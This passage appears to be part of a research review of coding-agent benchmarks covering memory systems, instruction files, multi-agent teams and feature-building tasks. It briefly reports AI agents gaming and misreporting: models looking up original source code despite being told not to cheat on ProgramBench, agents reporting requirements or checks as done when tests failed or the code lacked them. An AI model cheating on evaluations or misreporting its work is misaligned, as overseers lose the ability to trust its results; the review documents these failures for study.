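Chen and colleagues ran Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 344 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and blocked sources of published fixes. For each new task, the agent first solved the earlier tasks in date order while the memory system built its store. It then attempted the new task three times using that store. They tested three kinds of history: related tasks only, a mix of related and unrelated tasks, and a longer stretch of the project's development with up to 35 tasks.

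The new tasks fall into two groups, reported separately. The 133 improvement tasks had failed in at least two of three preliminary runs without memory. The 50 preservation tasks are a sample of the 211 that had succeeded in at least two of those runs. All figures below are percentages of runs. A rescue is a run with memory that succeeded where one without memory had failed, and a harm is the reverse.

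| Memory | Improvement: related | Mixed | Long | Preservation: related | Mixed | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Full trajectories | 39.1 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| A-MEM | 40.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| Mem0 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| MemOS | 36.8 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| Supermemory | 40.6 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.3 |
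| Claude-Mem | 41.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Average rescue, five systems | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Average harm, five systems | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Rescue minus harm gives the change in the resolve rate. Two sets of runs without memory would also disagree on some tasks, so this change is a better guide than either rate alone. On the improvement tasks, the systems usually helped, but harm cancelled more than half of the rescues. On the preservation tasks, they made little difference. If the 50 preservation tasks are typical of the 211 they came from, the five systems would raise the resolve rate across all 344 tasks by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

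Chen and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to increase harm, but their evidence is weak. Adding unrelated tasks raised average harm in both groups, but harm fell again with the long history, which contained more unrelated work. The evidence may be stronger for full trajectories, whose results on the preservation tasks fell from 97.3% to 90.0% as the history grew.

The researchers also read failed runs on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, and found 115 in which memory had visibly influenced the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong part of the code. For example, an agent that remembered removing negative discounts might remove the minus sign from the shop's refunds, which should be negative. In other runs, the agent accepted a memory whose assumptions did not fit the task, changed more code than the task required, or kept following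 a memory after a test had contradicted it.

With the full trajectories of old runs in its prompt, the agent took about 34% fewer steps than without memory, mainly because it searched and read less. The memory systems barely changed the number of steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that a full trajectory preserves the order of inspections, failed attempts and test results, which summaries leave out.

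That is plausible, but it may not explain the whole saving. On the improvement tasks, runs averaged 142 steps with related history and 115 when the researchers added unrelated tasks, which should not have helped. In VibeMemBench, a passage of everyday sentences with no software content also shortened the runs of all three models that received it. Extra text may lead an agent to stop sooner regardless of its content. Full trajectories also needed 16 to 33 million input tokens per improvement task, compared with about 6 million for the memory systems.

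### Why the two benchmarks give different impressions

Mem0 and A-MEM lowered every model's resolve rate by 1.8 to 5.5 points in VibeMemBench, but raised resolve rates by 2.8 to 6.3 points on MemDev-Bench's improvement tasks. At least three differences in design could explain the opposite results.

The two benchmarks selected tasks differently. VibeMemBench chose tasks on which memory had helped a fairly weak model, but the stronger models it tested could already solve many of them. MemDev-Bench's improvement tasks are those the tested model usually failed, so the model had more to gain from memory. The two benchmarks agree better on the preservation tasks, where the effects of Mem0 and A-MEM ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.7.

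MemDev-Bench and VibeMemBench also differed in which model produced the earlier experience. MemDev-Bench used the same model and harness for the earlier tasks and the new one, so the agent received memories of its own work. VibeMemBench used one reference setup to produce the history, which other models then had to use.

Finally, VibeMemBench inserted a single record before the run, while MemDev-Bench connected the systems to Claude Code and used each system's own way of supplying memories. Having more records was probably not the deciding factor, because in VibeMemBench Mem0 did no better than no memory even with five records.

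Neither benchmark varied these three things separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Both leave out the strongest proprietary models, which have less to gain on tasks of this difficulty.

### Lessons from other kinds of coding

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, asked whether memories help when they come from a different kind of task altogether. They used six benchmarks, ranging from programming contests to machine-learning research, and for each one retrieved memories only from the other five. GPT-5 mini received three memories per task in one of four formats. Its average pass@3 was:

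| Format | Average pass@3 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.3% |
| Full trajectory | 53.4% |
| Reusable sequence of commands | 53.8% |
| Summary of the run | 54.6% |
| General lesson | 56.0% |

General lessons did best, mostly because they described working habits such as inspecting the code before editing it and checking the result. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the improvements. In one case, a lesson about writing quick tests, drawn from a contest problem, helped the agent repair Django. When given trajectories, the agent sometimes copied commands that did not suit the new task.

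The gain is smaller for an agent that gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, general lessons raised pass@3 from 73% to 77%, but pass@1 only from 62.3% to 63.3%. In a comparison on three of the benchmarks, GPT-5 mini did better with lessons from its own runs than with those from two other models. This fits the suggestion that VibeMemBench's borrowed histories put the tested models at a disadvantage.

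These results are compatible with ExpeRepair's, in which concrete examples helped more than lessons. ExpeRepair's examples came from the same project as the task, so file names, test setup and error messages recurred. Those details are mostly a distraction when the task comes from a different project.

### Instruction files

Repository instructions are the simplest form of long-term memory. A developer or an agent writes them in a file, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, and the harness loads it in every run.

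*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four combinations of agent and model on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Files generated by the agents lowered the resolve rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the resolve rate by 2.4 points. None of these changes in the resolve rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

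The agents followed the instructions. They used the package tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex, also found no clear effect on correctness, but with 17 tasks it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. A good example of a useful instruction was the warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and took about a quarter less time to finish.

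Resolve rates may understate the value of these files, because hidden tests rarely check whether a patch follows a team's conventions. It therefore makes sense for the files to cover what the agent cannot easily discover from the code, such as a slow test suite, a required tool or a folder it must not touch.

An outdated instruction file can lead an agent to break code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the code used another, such as `print` versus logging. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code usually did so even while reporting the conflict. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

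Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. But in every project, the file was out of date and the code was current. Asking the agent to report conflicts is safer than telling it to follow the code, which would make it copy the old convention if a team had just adopted a new one and not yet converted its code.

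### When to store, retrieve and discard a memory

A repair is worth storing once there is better evidence for it than the agent's own test, such as a maintainer's decision to merge it. For this reason, MemDev-Bench counts only merged changes as related experience. The record should be short and include the error message, the files involved, the fix and the conditions under which it worked. A link to the full trajectory lets the agent look up the details without loading them every time.

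Retrieving memories on every task is hard to justify, since it adds text and can spoil a repair that would have succeeded anyway. VibeMemBench recommends supplying a memory only when the model is likely to fail without it. An agent cannot know this in advance, but a harness could wait until an attempt fails and then search memory using the error message, much as ExpeRepair does in its later rounds. Nobody has compared this rule with retrieval at the start.

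Similarity search cannot tell whether a memory is still true. If the shop renames a function, the old and new notes about it have almost the same wording, and *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) warns that a search will return both. Its remedy is an explicit rule by which a new fact replaces the old one. Other checks compare the memory with the code:

- *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes a tool that uses the version history of the file a memory cites to decide whether the memory is out of date.
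- *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) uses a script to find paths in instruction files that once existed but no longer do.
- GitHub Copilot checks each memory against the current code before using it and deletes it after 28 days, according to GitHub (2026).

These checks catch outdated facts more easily than lessons that do not apply. The discount lesson is wrong for refunds even if the file it is based on has not changed. Before using a memory, the agent should identify the assumptions behind it and confirm them in the current code, for example by checking whether the callers pass negative amounts as a workaround. The warning signs in a trajectory are an edit that copies an old fix before the agent has read the relevant code, and more edits of the same kind after a test has failed.

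Rules can also become unnecessary when the model improves. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) replayed five past mistakes from a personal repository of notes and scripts, with and without the rule or check added to prevent each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of them it avoided the mistake either way. The mistake that returned was an outdated count in the documentation, which an automatic check caught every time. The test was small, with only three runs per condition. Any team can repeat it after changing models by rerunning a few old tasks without the rules and deleting those that no longer make a difference.

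## Assigning roles and dividing work among agents

A role prompt is another instruction that may stop being useful when the model improves. The profile module described earlier can turn one model into several agents, each with its own prompt, while the harness passes results between them. For the discount bug, a team might have these profiles:

- Programmer: "Fix the issue with the smallest possible change."
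- Tester: "Write tests from the issue alone. Do not read the patch."
- Reviewer: "Look for callers that the patch could break. Do not edit files."

Agents on a team differ in their role descriptions, the information they see and the actions they can take, and together they make more model calls than a single agent would. Any of these differences could explain an improvement over a single agent, and early papers on agent teams usually changed several at once.

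### Four teams from 2023 and 2024

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models a software company in which agents communicate through documents. A product manager turns the user's request into a list of requirements, and an architect turns the requirements into files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager then assigns the files to engineers, and a quality engineer writes tests. The agents put their documents in a shared pool, and each reads only the kinds its role needs. The engineer runs its code and can retry up to three times after a failed test.

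*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead splits development into small subtasks and has a pair of agents work through each one in conversation, such as a reviewer who gives instructions and a programmer who carries them out. Before answering, the agent receiving instructions can ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a dependency. The pair talks for up to ten rounds, and only the result goes on to the next phase.

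*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses only two model-driven agents. The programmer writes a function, and the test designer writes tests from the task description without seeing the code. An ordinary script runs the tests and returns any errors to the programmer, for up to five rounds.

MapCoder, which Islam, Ali and Parvez (2024) designed for programming contests, has four stages. The model first writes similar problems with their solutions. It then uses each one to draft a plan for the new problem and rates its confidence in the plan. A coding agent follows the highest-rated plan, and a debugging agent repairs the program using the sample inputs and outputs in the problem statement. If the repairs fail, MapCoder moves to the next plan.

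All four papers removed parts of their systems to see what each contributed. The AgentCoder and MapCoder results below are for HumanEval with GPT-3.5.

| System | Part removed | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Every role except the engineer | 4.0 out of 4 for working code | 1.0 |
| ChatDev | Role descriptions in the prompts | 88% of programs ran | 58% |
| ChatDev | Requests for missing details | 88% of programs ran | 84% |
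| AgentCoder | Test designer, leaving the task's own few tests | 79.9% solved | 64.6% |
| AgentCoder | Running the tests, leaving the programmer to read them | 79.9% solved | 64.0% |
| MapCoder | Debugging | 80.0% solved | 66.0% |
| MapCoder | Planning | 80.0% solved | 70.0% |
| MapCoder | Similar problems | 80.0% solved | 76.0% |

The MetaGPT row comes from only two tasks. MapCoder's percentages can't come from all 164 HumanEval problems. They are consistent with a sample of 50, and if that was the sample size, the smallest difference between them is two problems.

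The teams also cost more to run. MetaGPT's extra roles raised the cost per program from $0.92 to $1.39. ChatDev used about 22,900 tokens per program, compared with 7,200 for GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the program in one step. MapCoder made 17 model calls per HumanEval problem and used 40 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

Comparisons between the systems are less reliable than the ablations. In MetaGPT's evaluation, people rated its programs 3.75 out of 4 for running correctly and ChatDev's 2.25. But in ChatDev's evaluation, 88% of its programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Current models can solve most of these small tasks alone, so the old scores are useful mainly as evidence of why teams helped.

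### Role wording, independence or computation

An experiment on role wording would change only each agent's description and keep the number of calls, the documents and the tools the same. ChatDev's ablation comes closest, but the descriptions that Qian and colleagues removed also contained instructions about the task. The programmer's description included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the agent wrote command-line programs. The reviewer's included an instruction to look carefully for bugs. The experiment is good evidence for giving specific instructions, but it doesn't show whether the job title "programmer" adds anything. Testing that would require giving an agent the same instructions without the title.

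MetaGPT's ablation has a similar problem, because each added role also added a document. A single agent that wrote the requirements and the design before coding might have done as well.

AgentCoder provides the best early evidence for having a separate agent write the tests. Huang and colleagues compared their team of agents with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation. The single agent solved 71.3% of HumanEval, 8.6 points less than the team, and only 61.0% of its tests were correct, compared with 87.8% of the test designer's. A model that has just overlooked an edge case in its code is likely to overlook it again in its tests. Part of the gap may come from the test designer's detailed prompt, which asks for ordinary cases, edge cases and large inputs. Separate agents can still misread an ambiguous issue in the same way, as with the discount of 20 that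 meant 20%.

A team of agents may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computation, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. MapCoder's results on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems, suggest how much this could matter. With GPT-3.5, MapCoder solved 12.7% of the problems, using about 35,000 tokens per problem. Five direct attempts, using about 4,000 tokens in total per problem, included a correct program for 11.2%. Identifying the correct program would require the hidden tests, but most of the benefit was available without roles. With GPT-4, the gap was wider, at 28.5% for MapCoder and 18.8% for five attempts. But MapCoder used as many tokens as 35 direct attempts, and Islam and colleagues tested no more than five.

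### One agent and several at the same cost

A much better comparison appeared in November 2026. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had Codex build whole programs from a specification, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo describes a Python library in words, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program that the agent can run but whose source it cannot read. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed:

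| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost per task, alone / with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 / $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 / $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 / $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 / $14.30 |

Lyu and colleagues found that subagents always helped a little, except when they ran on a cheaper model. The teams that improved cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. Their gains were small compared with the variation between runs, since two runs of the same setup on one ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task. When both setups had spent the same amount, the single agent did as well or better. Teams with cheaper subagents cost more than a single agent and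 scored lower.

Parallel work saved time at the start of NL2Repo tasks. After five minutes, the teams passed 47.2% of the tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agents, because those tests check each module separately. The teams had no such lead on ProgramBench, where the tests run the whole program.

Lyu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the team's advantage in a single agent. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. A short instruction to explore the supplied program before coding, and to check the results against it, raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The team's benefit here seems to have come mostly from checking more, which a single agent can also do. However, the median gain from the instruction was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for much of the average, and the instruction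 did little for the two newer models.

The paper concludes that the gain from subagents shrinks as models improve. The average gain on those 16 tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. But the median gain on the ten hard tasks in the random sample, which are among the 16, rose from 2.0 to 8.4. It is too early to assume that better models will make teams unnecessary.

A subagent also starts with an empty conversation, which saves space in the main agent's context window and can speed up progress. In a test of this effect, single agents worked for 8 to 12 hours on three hard tasks, then either continued the same conversation or had it cleared every three hours. The fresh sessions improved the program faster over the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were close in five. At equal cost, new teams starting from the same code gained no more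 than the fresh single sessions.

Teams may still have an advantage on very large programs. When both setups worked until their time ran out, the team finished with a clearly higher score on a tool for viewing differences between files, even at equal cost. The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. The single agent did better on a Solidity compiler. With only three tasks, it is hard to tell whether the file structure caused the difference in scores.

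Other recent comparisons also show little advantage for teams. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, found that single agents reviewed and revised code about as well as teams of specialists, and sometimes better. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), teams wrote more complete programs, but single agents' programs ran more reliably.

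In the best-known success of a large team, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a bootable Linux kernel, according to an industrial report that Lyu and colleagues cite. This is strong evidence that a team can complete a large program, but we cannot tell from one success what a single agent would have built with the same budget. Lyu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's experience with a research system, in which the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic added that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

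### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures called MAST from about 150 runs, then used it to label more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of poor verification in forecasting. The later agents in a sequence never checked whether the earlier ones had found solid evidence, and the team returned a confident but unsupported probability. A reviewer in a coding team could make the same mistake by accepting the programmer's report that all tests passed without checking it.

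MAST is a useful checklist for examining a failed run. It doesn't measure how much worse teams perform than single agents, because single agents also repeat steps and verify their work badly.

CooperBench makes that comparison for agents that work on the same codebase. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two compatible features whose code is likely to conflict. In 77.3% of the tasks, even the reference solutions conflict when merged. Two agents each implement one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. The harness then merges the two patches, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

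Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The extra computation evidently did not make up for the difficulty of coordinating. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop is unavoidable if each added agent brings another feature that must work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination probably did get harder, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

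Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' actions. They reduced merge conflicts but did not measurably raise the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of the runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of the other runs. These plans settled which agent would edit which lines. In one failed task, the agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

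Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent reported adding a check at particular lines, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not have seen this before the merge. Poor communication, such as an unanswered question, explained the other 26%.

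Better coordination can remove much of this loss. *Relic* (2026) tested its own system for organising agents on 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Pairs in the benchmark's ordinary setup solved 13 tasks, a single agent 26 and pairs using Relic 28. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance. CooperBench's tasks also overlap by design, so these results provide little evidence about work that separates cleanly.

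### Two correct patches that break each other

Suppose the shop still has the original discount bug, and two agents start from the same copy of the code. Agent A has to fix the bug. Agent B has to add a loyalty reward that takes 5 off the price. B notices that `apply_discount` adds its second argument and copies the workaround it finds in `invoice.py`:

```python
# Agent A changes pricing.py
def apply_discount(price, discount):
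    return price - discount      # previously: price + discount

# Agent B creates loyalty.py
from pricing import apply_discount

def loyalty_price(price):
    return apply_discount(price, -5)
```

A also removes the old workaround from `invoice.py`. Each agent then tests its own copy:

| Code | `apply_discount(100, 20)` should be 80 | `loyalty_price(50)` should be 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A's copy | 80, passes | Function does not exist |
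| B's copy | Not tested | 45, passes |
| Merged code | 80, passes | 55, fails |

The patches touch different files, so the version-control system merges them without a conflict. But the merged code computes 50 − (−5), so the loyalty reward now raises the price. A could not have found the new call by searching for callers, because `loyalty.py` was not in its copy. Running B's test again after the merge would catch the error. Even if B had written no test, searching the merged code for callers of `apply_discount` would catch it.

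*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling. Before work starts, each task declares which code it will change. The scheduler runs tasks together only if those areas do not overlap, and it merges a change to a shared function before the code that uses it. In the shop, A and B never edited the same file, so separate areas alone would not have prevented the failure, and the merge order matters too. The method depends on accurate declarations and on agents staying within them.

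For a team that wants to divide coding work, these results suggest a fairly strict rule:

- **Separate the edits.** Two agents should work in parallel only if neither will change a function, data format or rule that the other relies on. Otherwise one agent should do both parts, or the second part should start after the first is merged. In the example, B should have waited for A's fix.
- **Give each shared file one owner.** Other agents should ask the owner for a change instead of editing the file. If several agents need the same function, they should agree on its arguments, units and return value before anyone writes code, and the harness should give all of them the same written version.
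- **Merge in order of dependency.** The shared change goes in first. Every other agent then updates its copy and reruns its tests, and after each merge the harness runs all the agents' tests together with the existing suite.

By this rule, the forty files that pass negative discounts would suit a team once one agent has fixed `apply_discount`, because each correction is small, is in its own file, and follows the same convention. *Claim Plane* (2026) reports that Co-Coder, a system that divides tasks by their dependencies, improved accuracy and saved money and time when few dependencies crossed between agents. For a single bug like the original one, a second agent is more useful as an independent tester than as a second programmer.

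## Writing new features and whole programs

A tester can work from a bug report alone because the report describes something that goes wrong, but a feature request describes something that does not exist yet. Suppose the shop's owner writes, "Let customers reserve an item for a day." A search for "reserve" finds nothing, and a test that calls `reserve_item` fails only because the function is missing, so neither leads the agent to the code that has to change. The agent has to work out for itself that reservations affect the stock count and the checkout.

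The request also leaves out most of what the owner wants. The checkout should refuse to sell an item that someone else has reserved, and two customers should not both be able to reserve the last item in stock. The agent has to infer the correct behavior for reservations, whereas for the discount bug it could use the existing invoices and tests.

Early design choices then limit later work. An agent might store a reservation like this:

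```python
class Product:
    name: str
    stock: int
    reserved_by: str | None = None
```

Storing one name in each product's `reserved_by` field passes a test with one customer, but a second reservation overwrites the first even when five items are in stock. If the owner notices months later, someone has to create a separate list of reservations, change every function that reads `reserved_by` and convert the stored data, whereas the discount repair took edits to two files.

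### Features in an unfamiliar codebase

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to existing software. The researchers work for Toptal, a company whose network of engineers wrote the tasks. Each engineer wrote a ticket for a codebase they knew and solved it without publishing the solution. The median ticket has 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for current models, which partly explains the low scores.

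A typical task has ten weighted criteria, nearly all of them automatic checks. The score is the total weight of the criteria the agent meets, with two exceptions. Failing a blocker, a criterion the engineer considers essential, caps the score at a value such as 0.60. Failing a gate, such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero.

Suppose the reservation task gives 0.5 for reserving an item, 0.3 for ending the reservation after a day and 0.2 for protecting the last item, and that the last criterion is a blocker. An agent that meets only the first two criteria would score 0.8, but failing the blocker cuts this to 0.6. If the agent also edited an existing test, it would score 0.

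Each model attempted each task five times:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once / every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 / 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 / 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 / 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 / 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 / 0 |
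| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 / 0 |

The difference between the top two models is not statistically significant. It also depends on the researchers' decision to discard and repeat runs that hit the limit on steps or output, which affected 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. Counting those 27 runs as zeros would lower Opus 5.5's score to about 64%, level with Astra's. Astra was more consistent and took a median of 33 steps per run, compared with 160 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, so it would suit a user who can make several attempts and check them.

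Two other benchmarks test changes to existing codebases, and both come from companies with products to sell. One is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The prompts are informal, and many grading criteria cover unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if a bug appears in a function and its near-copy, the agent should fix both. Similarly, if a shop takes both reservations and telephone orders, both need the same stock check. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero rather than having its score capped.

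Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, whose reference solutions changed about half as many lines. Weaker models lost far more. Kimi K3, for instance, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition also made the criteria stricter and drew on more projects, so the larger code changes are only one possible cause of the lower scores.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, each run eight times per model, so the difference is 31 successful runs against 27, and replacing a single task could reverse it.

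In one of the ten tasks, an instruction of about 200 words contains at least nine separate requirements. The agent has to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own rate, some use an outside tax service and some charge no tax, while exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The code must also file each sale after payment, choose between test and live accounts, and show both parties' tax registrations on European invoices.

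### Requirements that colleagues hold

In many companies, nobody has written all the requirements in one place. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models in a simulated software company where a language model plays all 26 colleagues. In each of 101 assignments, every one in a different real project, the agent has to find out what to build, write the code and report what it has finished.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the agent starts with about 200 words of instructions and has eight hours. On average, six colleagues hold the important requirements, and the reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

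| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the rest | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Claude Opus 5.5 missed many requirements and failed to implement some that it had learned. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it did not ask again. Requirements that it had learned but failed to implement accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. Of the 826 requirements that it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

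Real colleagues might answer differently from simulated ones, or remind the agent about an unanswered question. Another model also classified the agent's behaviour, so the breakdown of that behaviour is less certain than the test results. Still, better communication would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, the share of tests it passed rose to almost 79%, but it still completed eight assignments.

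### Why most of the requirements is not enough

An agent completes a task only if it meets every requirement. If it meets each of n independent requirements with probability p, the probability of a complete result is

pⁿ

If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 requirements, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would meet 19 requirements on average but still miss at least one in almost two-thirds of its attempts. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

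The formula may also explain why Astra's extra tests did not produce more completed assignments. With 20 requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% raises the chance of meeting all of them only from about 0.01% to 0.9%. Large improvements in the average share of requirements met have little effect on completion until that average is close to 100%.

Real requirements, however, are not independent. One misunderstanding can break several of them, and a model can meet every requirement of an easy task but almost none of a hard one. If an ExpertCrowd-SWE task had ten independent criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met each at its average rate of 67.3%, it would meet all ten only about 2% of the time. It actually got full credit in 26.6% of its runs. The formula therefore shows that a high average can coexist with few complete results, but it can't be used to calculate one score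 from the other.

The same gap appears in the narrower task of writing payment integrations. On a benchmark by the payments company Stripe, agents scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of their runs passed every required check, according to *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026).

A partial score is useful if a programmer will finish the work, but the share of complete results matters more when an agent works unattended. Checking each requirement separately before the agent stops could raise that share. If the agent caught and corrected half of the missed requirements in the example this way, the success rate for each requirement would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and the share of complete results from 36% to 60%. The check has to start from the original request, though, because the agent's own list of requirements may be incomplete.

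### Rebuilding a program from scratch

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which Lyu and colleagues used to compare single agents with teams, leaves the whole design to the model. It contains 200 open-source programs, compiled and with their source code removed. The agent has to reproduce each program's behaviour from the compiled copy and the documentation, using any programming language and file layout. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code.

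Here the agent can discover all the missing requirements. If the documentation does not explain what an option does, the agent can run the original program with that option and observe the result. The hidden tests compare the new program's output with the original's. To create them, another agent explored the original program and recorded its output for many inputs. The researchers then discarded tests that a dummy program could pass. Because the tests check only behaviour, any design that works can pass.

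In May 2026, none of the nine models tested rebuilt a program that passed every test. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Passing every test is a strict standard because the median task has 770 of them. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 46% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, passed about four-fifths of the tests on average in Lyu and colleagues' comparison.

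Models may remember the source code of well-known programs, so Yang and colleagues also required them to use a different language from the original. Two Claude Opus models did worse, but three GPT models improved by 4.2 points each. It's unclear from these results how much the models relied on memory, because the rule also changed which language they wrote in. When models had internet access, the researchers told them not to cheat, but a panel of model judges flagged cheating by three of the four models on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly looking up the source code.

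*AgentSWE* (2026) compares creating AI agents from a written requirement with editing existing ones. The best average score was 19.1 for creating and 31.6 for editing. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much existing code helps. Some of the new agents looked complete but did not work, and others worked only on the examples that the builder could see.

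### Why these scores cannot be ranked

GPT-6 Astra took part in four of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | A ticket and a public codebase | Weighted criteria, with caps and gates | 63.7% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | An informal request and a codebase | Weighted criteria, or zero after any failed blocker | 42.8% |
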